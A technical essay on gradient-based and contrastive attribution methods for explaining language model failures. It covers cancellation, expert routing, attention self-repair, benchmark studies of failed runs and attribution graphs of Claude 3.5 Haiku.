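If f = a − b, with a = b = 5 and a baseline of zero for both, the output is 0 at both the input and the baseline. Integrated Gradients gives 5 to a and −5 to b, which sum to the change in the output, as completeness requires. Both scores are correct, but a reader who saw only their sum could conclude that neither input had any effect.

The information is lost if a and b are two coordinates of the same token's embedding and the software adds their scores to get one score per token, because the token then scores zero. Adding the absolute values instead gives 10, which shows that the token had a strong influence but not in which direction. Scores can also cancel when a researcher adds them up across all the words in a sentence.

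Cancellation can also be part of the failure. If a model alternates between two answers because the prompt supports both equally, the difference between their logits is close to zero. The attributions for that difference may then sum to almost nothing, even when some passages strongly raise the score of one answer or the other. Detecting this requires looking at the positive and negative attributions separately.

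A network component can influence the output both directly and through later layers. Suppose its direct effect is +10 and its indirect effect is −9, for a total of +1. If attribution patching overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues note that the estimate can be too small by orders of magnitude when the two effects cancel more closely.

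AtP\* deals with this using GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass with one layer's gradient set to zero each time. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates. If a single layer carries the whole indirect effect in the example, dropping that layer leaves an estimate of 10. In a 36-layer model like Pythia-12B, the average would be about 0.38. That is still below the true value of 1, but nearly four times the original estimate, and could move the component up the ranking. GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results.

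On the Barcelona prompt, GradDrop greatly improved the ranking of three important neurons that ordinary attribution patching had missed. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as would happen if indirect effects cancelled most of the direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so its low score must have had another cause, perhaps two indirect paths that cancelled each other.

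This cancellation depends heavily on the prompt, and GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend AtP\* for single pairs of prompts and simpler versions for larger sets. A developer investigating one failed run, with only one prompt, is more exposed to cancellation than a researcher studying a behaviour across hundreds of examples.

### Choices that have no slope

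In a mixture-of-experts model, a router picks the experts that process each token. Suppose the router uses one expert when the input x is below 0.5, so that the output is f = x, and another when x is 0.5 or higher, so that f = x + 2. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output goes from 0 to 3. The slope is 1 on both sides of the switch, so Integrated Gradients gives x a score of 1 and misses the jump of 2. Taking more steps along the path does not help, because the measured slope is 1 at every step.

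The program could instead use the second expert along the whole path. The output then rises by 1, from 2 at the baseline to 3, so the attribution of 1 is complete. But this calculation leaves out the switch, which supplied two thirds of the original change.

The same reservation applies to Nguyen's experiment with OLMoE. Freezing the router's choices narrowed the gap between the attributions and the score change, but those choices may have influenced the answer. Freezing gave the smaller gap on all 60 questions with 50 steps, and on 57 of them with 200 steps.

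Two further checks suggest the switching was the main cause of the gap. Nguyen's program was accurate to within one part in 100,000 on a linear model, where Integrated Gradients should be exact. Pilot runs on two other mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Mixtral-8x7B, also produced large, erratic gaps when the router chose experts afresh, although freezing its choices did not bring them close to zero.

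In a second test, insertion, Nguyen restored the tokens in order of attribution. This also beat a random order, for 78% of the targets compared with 91% in the deletion test. The size of the gap was only weakly correlated with the quality of the ranking (−0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion).

Gradients can show which words in a prompt mattered to a mixture-of-experts model, but not whether the model failed because it sent a token to the wrong expert. The weights the router assigns to the chosen experts have a gradient, but the choice of experts does not. To test whether that choice caused the failure, a developer would have to force the model to use a different expert and run it again.

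### Self-repair in attention

Self-repair occurs when other parts of a model compensate for a part that a researcher has removed, so the removed part seems unimportant. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of self-repair caused by the softmax in attention.

In their example, three positions have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Removing the first score moves all the weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Removing only the second score also leaves the output at 1. Removing both changes it to 0.

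The gradient gives the same misleading result. If a is the list of attention scores, s the weights and z the output under explanation, then

∂z/∂a(j) = s(j) · Σ s(k) · (g(j) − g(k))

where g(k) is the slope of z with respect to the weight on position k. Raising one score increases its own weight and reduces the others. If the other positions that receive weight contribute the same information, g(j) − g(k) is zero for those positions, and the gain and the loss cancel. The gradient with respect to the score therefore vanishes even though the gradient with respect to the weight may be large.

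Real weights are never exactly zero, so a more realistic example uses weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 with the same values. The gradient for the first score is 0.49 × 0.02, or about 0.01. Removing that score lowers the output from 0.98 to 0.96, while removing the first two scores lowers it to 0.

Edin and colleagues call their remedy Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM). It recalculates the attention weights with a softmax temperature of 2, which makes them more even, but only in the backward pass. In the example, the weights become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the formula then gives a gradient of 0.04 instead of 0.01. The larger value is meant to approximate the effect of changing several scores together.

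GIM makes two other corrections. Transformers repeatedly rescale their hidden vectors to a standard size, so removing one component enlarges the rest. For example, dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, makes the second component 0.8. Without the first component, the length is 4 and the second component becomes 1. GIM leaves out this effect by treating the scaling factor as a constant. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, because gradient × input would otherwise count that input twice, as in the earlier product example.

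The researchers tested GIM on a benchmark for finding circuits, which are small sets of internal connections that reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. The main score measures how well circuits of different sizes reproduce the behaviour, and higher is better. Averaged over four models and several tasks, GIM scored 2.13. Attribution patching scored 1.56 with Integrated Gradients and 0.93 without, and random selection scored 0.27. On a second score, which ignores whether a connection helps or hinders the behaviour, GIM scored about the same as attribution patching with Integrated Gradients.

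It is less clear how much of this gain comes from correcting self-repair. Edin and colleagues removed each correction in turn on a related task, ranking the input tokens, and measured how far the prediction fell after they deleted the highest-ranked tokens. For the small model Gemma-2 2B on yes-or-no questions, the complete method scored 0.59, compared with 0.53 without the temperature change, 0.37 without the constant scaling factor and 0.09 without the halving. For Qwen-2.5 3B, leaving out the temperature change raised the score from 0.61 to 0.66. In these examples, the two simpler corrections contributed most of the improvement.

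Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input. They searched the most influential 1% of attention weights for cases where several positions contributed nearly the same information, and found an average of 65 to 1,200 per input, depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on the thresholds they chose, but suggest that redundancy is normal in attention.

A repetition loop could make the problem much worse because each repeat adds positions with similar contents, although the experiments did not include loops. In the example, two positions shared 98% of the weight. If 50 copies shared it instead, the gradient for each copy's score would fall from about 0.01 to 0.0004. The gradients for all the copies would add up to about 0.02, but removing all the copies would lower the output by 0.98.

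GIM also assumes that whatever changes one attention score will change the redundant ones too. This is reasonable when measuring how the repeated sentence as a whole affects the output. But the small gradient may be correct for a single copy, because removing only that copy would barely change the output.

RelP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, avoids differentiating through the attention softmax by holding the attention weights constant in the backward pass. It also holds the scaling factors and part of each neuron's response constant, and halves the gradient at multiplications. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used RelP to find the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject in Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly. RelP outperformed Integrated Gradients in nearly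 all the paper's comparisons and needed one backward pass instead of ten.

Arora and colleagues report that RelP was the best attribution method on the same benchmark where Edin and colleagues claim the top result for GIM, but the main GIM comparison does not include RelP. For failed runs, the choice between the two methods depends partly on the suspected cause. RelP treats attention weights as constants, so it can trace what the model copied from each position but not why it attended to that position. If the model failed because it attended to the wrong sentence, RelP could identify the sentence but not what led the model to attend to it.

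### Undefined gradients

NaN values are usually easy to spot, but their source quickly becomes hard to trace. The gradient of an internal unit is a sum over all the paths from that unit to the target, so a NaN on any one path makes the whole sum NaN. This happens even if the path has a weight of zero, because 0 × NaN is NaN. With Integrated Gradients, a NaN at one of 50 steps makes the average NaN.

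A gradient can be undefined even when the model's output is normal. Suppose a program returns √x for positive x and 0 otherwise. At x = 0 it correctly returns 0. But in the backward pass, common software may still calculate the slope of the unused square root, which is infinite at 0, and multiply it by zero to exclude it. Infinity times zero is undefined, so the gradient is NaN.

Computing entropy can cause a similar error. Some decoding rules exclude unlikely tokens by setting their logits to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero. The term p log p is then zero times minus infinity, which should count as zero, but a simple program returns NaN. Leaving the excluded tokens out of the sum solves the problem.

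Replacing every NaN in a finished attribution with zero is a poor repair because it makes an unknown contribution look like no contribution. A developer should first check whether the forward pass contains a NaN. If it does, the failure is numerical and has to be fixed before attribution. If it doesn't, the error is in the attribution program, and the developer can still explain the model's output after fixing that program.

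### Correct answers have the same problems

Most of these mechanisms also affect confident, correct answers, so it would usually be a mistake to treat a tiny gradient in a failed run as a symptom of the failure.

| Mechanism | On a confident correct answer | Failed runs where it may matter more |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated softmax | Yes, and strongest when confidence is highest | Confident errors, and loops whose tokens have become very probable |
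| Flat distribution | No | Steps where the model was undecided |
| Saturated units | Yes | No particular kind |
| Cancellation | Yes | Near-ties between two answers |
| Discrete routing | Yes, in mixture-of-experts models | Runs where the choice of expert contributed to the failure |
| Self-repair | Yes | Loops and prompts with repeated information |
| NaN values | Only if they arise in the backward pass | Runs whose logits are undefined |

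Research on these mechanisms has mostly studied successful predictions. Kramár and colleagues chose their city prompts partly because a smaller Pythia model predicted the answers well, and Arora and colleagues studied verbs that the model usually gets right. The table's last column is therefore inferred from how each mechanism works, not measured by comparing failed and successful runs.

A developer can check a suspicious gradient by running the same attribution on a similar prompt that the model handles correctly. If an attention score has a gradient near zero in both runs, the small value alone is weak evidence about the cause of the failure. If it is near zero only in the failed run, the developer still needs to find out whether the model stopped using that information or began to receive it from several places at once.

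## Comparing the failure with a correct alternative

Running the same attribution on a failed prompt and a successful one compares two runs. A researcher can also stay within the failed run and compare the token the model wrote with a better one for the same position. This is contrastive attribution, and its target is the difference between the two logits:

Δ = z(wrong token) − z(better token)

Researchers call the better token the contrast token, or the foil. Inputs with positive scores pushed the model towards the wrong token, and those with negative scores towards the contrast token.

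### Why one word and not another

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) adapted the idea to language models. In one of its examples, GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, which here is "from". "From" matters because it rules out every verb without "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model wrote "barking" rather than "walking". The contrastive version credits "dog" when "barking" is compared with "crying", and "stop" when it is compared with "walking".

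The attributions change because evidence that supports both tokens cancels out. With gradient × input, an input's contrastive score is its score for one token minus its score for the other. Suppose "from" scores 5.0 for "barking" and 4.9 for "crying", while "dog" scores 2.0 and −1.0. An explanation of "barking" alone would rank "from" first, but the contrastive explanation ranks "dog" first, with a score of 3.0 compared with 0.1 for "from".

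Yin and Neubig tested this on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". Grammar determines which input word the choice should depend on, in this case "Katherine". Across 12 sentence types and two models, contrastive scores generally identified that word better than ordinary scores, which did not always outperform random numbers. For most methods, the advantage grew with the distance between that word and the prediction.

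In one study, ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had given a higher probability. GPT-2's choice was wrong in half of the examples. Some students saw scores from erasure, which measures how the output changes when a token's embedding is set to zero.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses when the model was right | Correct guesses when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
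| None | 74.50% | 48.25% |
| Gradient × input | 78.25% | 49.75% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 79.00% | 52.25% |
| Erasure | 79.00% | 47.25% |
| Contrastive erasure | 77.00% | 52.25% |

Contrastive explanations raised the students' overall accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount. Even with these explanations, though, the students could hardly predict the model's errors. Random guessing would score 50%, and each figure in the last column comes from about 400 guesses, too few to distinguish 52.25% from chance. The method was more useful for explaining an error after the fact. When GPT-2 produced a pronoun of the wrong gender, for example, the scores often pointed to a gender-neutral name, or to a name or pronoun of the opposite gender, earlier in the text.

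### Finding the two tokens in a real failure

A failed benchmark answer rarely has an obvious correct alternative to pair it with, as "herself" has in "himself". Tan and colleagues had to find one for each of their 926 failures. Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, produced the failures on IFEval (instruction following), MATH (mathematics problems) and EvalPlus (coding). The larger Qwen3-4B produced those on GAIA2, where a model acts as an agent in simulated apps and the input averages 12,374 tokens. The researchers used greedy decoding for all runs and switched off the models' thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering, except on GAIA2.

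Four other language models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, each proposed the earliest wrong token. Human annotators then checked the cases where at least two of the four agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two models agreed to within three tokens in 87% to 89% of cases, but on the exact token in only 56% to 74%. A difference of three tokens can matter because each position has its own logits. For example, if the error is a forbidden comma, the word after it comes from a separate prediction, and its attribution could look quite different.

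Tan and colleagues looked for the contrast token among the failing model's ten most probable tokens at that position. They took the highest-ranked one that led to a correct continuation when substituted for the wrong token. If none of the ten did, they tried the top ten of a larger Qwen3 model, and as a last resort they chose a token by hand that met the same requirement. Without this requirement, a researcher might explain why the model preferred one token to another when that preference had nothing to do with the failure.

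Δ must be at least 1 because rounding can shift the logit difference by up to about 0.5 when a model runs in a different number format.

### What the attributions showed

Tan and colleagues then used AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation designed for attention, to divide Δ among the input tokens. They excluded the start-of-text marker and other special tokens, which often receive very large scores regardless of content. Two annotators examined each result and classified the cause as visible in the input tokens' scores, visible only in an attribution graph (a map of how contributions pass between the model's layers), or visible in neither.

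One IFEval prompt asks for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style and forbids commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The attribution compared the comma with a contrast token, "and". The word "commas" in the prompt should have had a clearly negative score, meaning that it pushed the model away from the comma. The score was clearly negative in Qwen3-4B but not in Qwen3-0.6B. Tan and colleagues call the smaller model's failure underweighting a relevant token.

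The same example shows how much the attribution method matters. The plain gradient gave its highest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", whereas AttnLRP highlighted "not allowed" and "commas". Perhaps "commas" had a sizeable positive score in the small model, which would reconcile this with the missing negative score. Mentioning commas to forbid them would then have made a comma more likely.

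The opposite pattern is overweighting an irrelevant token. In an EvalPlus problem, the model had to return the even digits between two numbers, a and b, regardless of which was larger. It began its loop with "a" instead of the smaller number. An earlier "(a" in the prompt had a high score in Qwen3-0.6B and a much lower one in Qwen3-8B.

On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the input scores alone were enough to identify a cause in most of the cases the researchers analysed. Underweighting was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks, but on MATH, the fourth, a substantial share of the errors stayed unexplained even with attribution graphs. In one of them, the model had worked out that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, then wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1. The error comes from the calculation, not from any word in the prompt. Tracing it would probably require scores for individual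 neurons, whereas these graphs treat each layer's whole hidden vector at a position as one unit.

An attribution graph can also locate an error without fully explaining it. One prompt told the model to repeat the request word for word and then suggest two product names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model should have opened a bracket, but it wrote "First" with a logit lead of 5.25. In the graph, support for the bracket jumps at layer 16 and briefly overtakes support for "First", which then gains more in layers 18, 20 and 23. The graph does not show why an instruction that the model had already carried out still had so much influence.

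All these categories depend on human judgment. Before the two annotators discussed their definitions, they agreed on the category for 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the MATH cases and 47% of the EvalPlus cases. After the discussion, they agreed on 88% of the cases in a new EvalPlus round. Underweighting is an especially loose diagnosis, because nobody knows how much weight "commas" should have had. If an answer breaks a rule, a low score for that rule is also partly just another description of the failure.

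Comparing the small model with larger ones gives the diagnosis some support. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B corrected most of the small model's IFEval choices, and their attributions shifted towards the contrast token. Some of this shift is arithmetic, because the scores add up roughly to Δ and so must become more negative overall if Δ becomes negative. The words of the instruction contributed to the shift, which is more informative. Their average score was not negative in the smallest model but was clearly negative in the larger ones.

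### Masking the blamed tokens

To compare attribution methods, Tan and colleagues took 60 randomly chosen failures from the four benchmarks and masked the input tokens in order of attribution score. They counted how many tokens they had to mask before the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice.

| Method | Average number of tokens masked | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
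| CP-LRP, another LRP variant | 2.0 | 100% |
| Plain gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

This is good evidence that the highest-scoring tokens affected the error, because masking two arbitrary tokens in a prompt of fifty or more would be unlikely to change a clear preference. However, the test did not include a random order for comparison, and it counted an error as removed when any other token took first place, even an incorrect one.

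The plain gradient represents gradient methods poorly because it measures sensitivity, not contribution. The test did not include gradient × input or Integrated Gradients. AttnLRP also relies on a backward pass, so the result supports using better rules for that pass, not abandoning gradients.

### The failures that never entered the analysis

Contrastive attribution needs a wrong token, a valid contrast token and a clear gap between them, and most of the failures lacked at least one. Tan and colleagues report the share of failures they excluded at each stage. The last row is the sum of the four excluded shares and the usable share.

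| | IFEval | GAIA2 | MATH | EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures collected | 265 | 300 | 91 | 270 |
| Unbounded generation | 17.3% | 12% | 6.7% | 0% |
| No identifiable wrong token | 0% | 5% | 6.7% | 43.3% |
| No valid contrast token | 67.3% | 68% | 37.7% | 36.8% |
| Logit difference too small | 1.9% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Usable | 20.8% | 17.0% | 40.7% | 19.6% |
| Total | 107.3% | 102.0% | 105.1% | 99.7% |

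The IFEval, MATH and GAIA2 columns add up to more than 100%. If every failure either passed or dropped out at one stage, each column would total 100% apart from rounding. The MATH percentages also can't come from the 91 collected failures, since 37.7% of 91 is 34.3, which isn't a whole number. The percentages may describe a different sample, or some failures may count at more than one stage.

The number of usable cases is also uncertain. The main results imply about 55 for IFEval, 53 for EvalPlus and 37 for MATH, but an appendix described as covering all the clean failures on these benchmarks gives 21, 19 and 17. The percentages are therefore best treated as approximate. It is still clear that the analysis omitted most failures and that the main reason on three of the four benchmarks was the lack of a valid contrast token. On EvalPlus, the more common reason was that the researchers could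 not find a first wrong token.

Unbounded generation, where a run continues until an outside limit stops it, removed about one in six IFEval failures from the data. Such a run contains thousands of tokens, and there may be no single position where a different token would have led to a proper ending. In a small side experiment, Tan and colleagues switched thinking mode on for the 21 clean IFEval cases. One of them turned into an unbounded run, and they excluded it from the comparison.

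The strict test for contrast tokens may be unnecessary. For 12 failures, the researchers tried three more contrast tokens each and compared the new rankings with the original. On average, 7.51 of the top ten tokens favouring the error stayed the same. The researchers conclude that looser contrasts could be acceptable, even ones from which the model is too weak to recover.

A looser contrast would admit many more failures, but the evidence for it is limited. The 12 cases already had a baseline contrast token, so they don't show what happens on failures where nobody found one. Some overlap is also inevitable because all these targets contain the logit of the same wrong token. A looser contrast would help with wrong answers that no single substitution can repair. It would do little for the 43.3% of EvalPlus failures that have no identifiable wrong token, and it would not by itself bring back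 the unbounded runs.

### Research on prompts that models get right

Most research on the internal workings of language models avoids this problem by studying tasks that the model can do. One of the best-known studies, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), examines how GPT-2 small continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The paper traces this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, the units within each layer that move information between positions.

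Wang and colleagues kept the prompts that the model got wrong, but the task was easy and there were few of them. Across 100,000 sentences built from templates, GPT-2 small gave the right name ("Mary") a higher logit than the wrong one ("John") in 99.3% of cases. The target was again a difference between two logits, the right name's minus the wrong name's.

The choice of contrast affects how often a model seems to succeed. "Mary" had an average probability of 49%, so much of the probability went to words other than the two names. A prompt on which the model would have written "the" still counts as a success if "Mary" beats "John". Later studies let the model generate its own next word and found more errors. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-2 small scored 92% on such sentences, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reports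 79.7%. Neither study used exactly the same sentences as Wang and colleagues, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole difference.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find the internal states that matter when a model recalls a fact. According to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), the method scores each state by its contribution to a correct factual prediction. If a model names the wrong city, there is no correct prediction to trace, and the score does not measure which states produced the wrong name.

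Newer benchmarks have kept this focus. MIB, the benchmark that Mueller and colleagues built to compare methods for finding circuits, covers four tasks, including indirect objects, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Its designers state that a model should generally perform a task well for an analysis of its mechanism to be meaningful. The main measure depends on this too:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

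Here m is the difference between the logits of two answers, and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. If m is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and 0 for the empty model, the circuit recovers 75% of the behaviour. The ratio stops being useful when the model can't do the task, because there is almost no correct behaviour to recover. If m is only 0.1 for the full model, a circuit that happens to reach 0.3 scores 300%.

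The two answers in m are the correct answer to the prompt and the correct answer to an altered version of it, such as the same question with the options in a different order. Neither is the model's own mistake. MIB has a second score that gives credit for finding components that hinder the right answer. These components could help explain errors, but the benchmark only covers tasks where the model is expected to do well.

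*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a shared challenge in which researchers competed on these tasks in late 2025. The 2026 RelP study of verb agreement also kept to a task that the model does well. Tan and colleagues, along with Moghadasi and Ghaderi, are exceptions because they started from failures.

### What gets lost

A sample of clean failures cannot show how common each cause is among all failures. Tan and colleagues attributed 14 cases in one set of 20 IFEval failures to underweighting alone. If the same proportion held for every usable IFEval failure, and these were 20.8% of the total, underweighting alone would account for about 15% of all IFEval failures. The 79% that were not usable had no attribution, so the true share could be anywhere between 15% and 94%.

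The sample probably isn't representative either. It included a failure only if one different token would have corrected the answer. That favours slips on tasks the model could do over failures where it lacked the ability. A developer who relied on the published patterns might rewrite prompts to emphasise instructions when fixing most of the failures would have required a more capable model.

Some mechanisms may appear only when a model fails. Wang and colleagues found a possible case after mapping their circuit in GPT-2 small. The circuit detects which name occurs twice, so they wrote passages in which both names occur twice. One passage introduces John and Mary, adds "Mary had a good day" and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model gave the wrong name the higher logit in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. In a control test, where the added sentence mentioned John instead of Mary,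 it did so in 0.4% of cases.

Some of the heads in the circuit also attended to the second "Mary", which was absent from the original sentences. Wang and colleagues say they do not fully understand what happens in these passages. The circuit therefore did not fully explain the errors, although it reproduced 87% of the logit difference on ordinary prompts.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found a stranger example in the same task. They used 300 sentences in which one person gives another a drink, a book, the keys or one of five other things. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255. When they generated new sets of sentences, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%. Researchers had treated these objects as interchangeable. If they had studied only correct answers, they would have kept three of the 45 "keys" sentences and might never have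 noticed the problem.

The third loss concerns errors that build up. A program can be wrong because its whole approach is wrong, even though each line follows sensibly from the one before. An agent can make several small misjudgments that only cause trouble together. Reducing such a failure to a contrast between two tokens would attribute it to whichever step an annotator happened to choose. Tan and colleagues suggest comparing whole phrases or reasoning steps in future work. But a correct step can have many wordings and lengths, so a researcher would again have to choose one as the alternative, and the result could depend on that choice.

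### The case for clean examples

Clean cases are still a good place to start. Wang and colleagues compare them to model organisms in biology, where studying one species in detail leads to discoveries about others. Their study supports the comparison, since they used the circuit found on correct prompts to design prompts that made the model fail. They concede that someone could have found those prompts without the circuit, given enough effort.

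Clean cases also make it easier to tell whether an explanation is right. When a contrast token has been shown to repair the answer, the logit difference is clearly connected to the failure. Without that requirement, researchers could choose whichever plausible alternative gives the most appealing attribution.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's attempt to explain the "keys" failures shows how easily a set of failures can mislead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's hidden vector as a short list of active features, many of which have readable labels. One feature, labeled "cryptographic keys", was about 56 times as active on the failed sentences as on the successful ones. An obvious explanation was that GPT-2 had confused door keys with encryption keys and lost track of the names.

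Tests did not support the hypothesis that this feature alone caused the failures. If it had, removing its contribution from the hidden vectors should have increased the number of correct "keys" sentences, but the number fell from three to two. In four new runs with different sentences, other features ranked highest. The cause remains unknown, but it could be several features acting together or something in an earlier layer.

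One phrase accounted for 42 of the 61 failures, so an average over all of them mostly reflected sentences with the word "keys". Without those sentences, the number of features that differed significantly between failures and successes dropped from 146 to 5, partly because only 19 failures were left. A researcher who collects failures without sorting them risks explaining what the prompts have in common rather than why the model failed.

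A real failure can sometimes be compared with a nearly identical input on which the model succeeds. GPT-2 small usually fails on a sentence with "the keys" and succeeds on the same sentence with "the ball". Activation patching between the two runs could show which internal values restore the right name. Tan and colleagues point out that such pairs are often hard to construct for real-world failures. In a GAIA2 task with 12,000 tokens of input, nobody knows in advance which word to change, and there may be no small change that makes the model succeed.

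## What attribution graphs leave out

When input scores did not explain an error, Tan and colleagues used attribution graphs whose nodes were whole hidden vectors. A better-known kind of graph, which Anthropic introduced in two papers in March 2025, divides the model much more finely. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Both papers describe what the method misses, and three of these omissions matter for failed outputs.

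### From a prompt to a graph

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer typically has a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each position separately. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes a graph of neurons hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. Like a sparse autoencoder, it turns the hidden vector at each layer into a few active features, but it uses them to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises both inaccuracy and the use of many features at once. Many of the features respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token.

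For a given prompt, the researchers then build a substitute for the model. They replace the MLPs with features and fix the attention weights and the normalisation layers' scaling factors at their values from the real model's run. The features never reproduce the MLPs perfectly, so they add the missing part at each layer and position as a constant, called an error node. With these corrections, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt.

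Because so much is constant, an active feature has a linear effect on the total input of a later one. The edge from a source s to a target t has the value

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source, and w(s→t) is the slope of the target's total input with respect to that activation. This is gradient × input, applied to features instead of tokens. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on a later "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2 to the later feature's input. The incoming edges add up to that feature's total input, and the feature becomes active if the total passes a threshold. The researchers trace these edges back from the logit of one output token to the prompt.

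The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. A pruning step adds up the strength of all paths from each node to the output and removes the weakest nodes. It typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. The researchers then group the remaining features by meaning and test the result by suppressing or boosting a group in the real model.

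For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with features for capitals to raise the logit of "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

Like other attribution methods, attribution graphs explain a single number, but it doesn't have to be a logit. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the same kind of graph but starts from the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in the hidden vector. A developer could use this to study a failure that no single token reveals, provided a probe can detect it.

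### The apology that never came

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model, which did not know the name, apologised and said it could find no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced back from "I", the first word of the apology, and found a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so declining seems to be the model's default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this activation. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the group, and the model answers "Basketball".

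The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the model began its reply about Batkin with "I" 99.7% of the time. Boosting the "known answer" features cut this to 9% and made "Chess" the most likely reply, at 51%. Boosting the "can't answer" features on the Jordan question lowered "Basketball" from 99.9% to 34% and made an apology more likely than an answer. But boosting the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, and the other changes worked only at strengths well above the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

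The same circuit may explain a hallucination. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, perhaps because the name was familiar, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model apologised instead. Explaining the hallucination therefore means explaining why the model answered at all, as well as why it chose that title.

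The default attribution graph includes only active features, so it leaves out features that were suppressed. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +5 from the chat format and −8 from a familiar name. Its total input is −3, which is below the threshold, so its activation and every edge leaving it are zero. Without the familiar name, its activation would have been 5. With a weight of 2 on the first word of an apology, it would have added 10 to that word's logit.

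None of this appears in a graph of the word the model actually wrote. The graph's contributions still add up to that word's logit, so a completeness check would not reveal the gap. The gradient does not help either, because it is zero through a silent feature, as it is through a saturated unit.

### Searching for suppressed features

A researcher who suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph and trace what suppressed it. Finding a candidate is harder, since nearly all of the 30 million features are inactive at any token. Ameisen and colleagues describe comparing two similar prompts, such as the questions about Batkin and Jordan, and examining every feature active in at least one of them. They expect paired prompts to be central to much future work. Like activation patching, this method requires a matching prompt, in this case one that activates the missing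 feature.

Ameisen and colleagues also suggest a search that needs no second prompt. A researcher would remove active features one at a time and list the inactive features that then switch on, those "one ablation away" from being active. In the example, removing the familiar-name feature raises the total input to the "can't answer" feature from −3 to 5, so the search would find it. If two features each suppressed it by 8, the total input would be −11, and removing either one would raise it only to −3, so the search would miss it. Such redundancy seems plausible, because several "known answer" features were active even in the Karpathy example. Ameisen and colleagues did not report a test of the search.

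Another way to look for suppression is to study the connections between features across many prompts. The obstacle is that millions of features share the same hidden vector, so almost any two of them have some weight between them, even if they never affect each other in practice. Ameisen and colleagues filter out these spurious weights by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

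E[a(s) · a(t)] / E[a(t)]

If one feature always suppresses another completely, the product a(s) · a(t) is zero on every prompt, so the filter removes the connection that a researcher studying suppression would want to find.

More recent work has made active inhibitors easier to identify. *ADAG* (2026) automatically groups and labels nodes, which in this case are individual neurons, and separates groups that support the output from groups that oppose it. On the Dallas prompt, switching off an inhibitory group that it labelled "not[southern capitals]" raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%. This group was active, whereas a unit that others have suppressed has little or no activation, which leaves such a method little to group.

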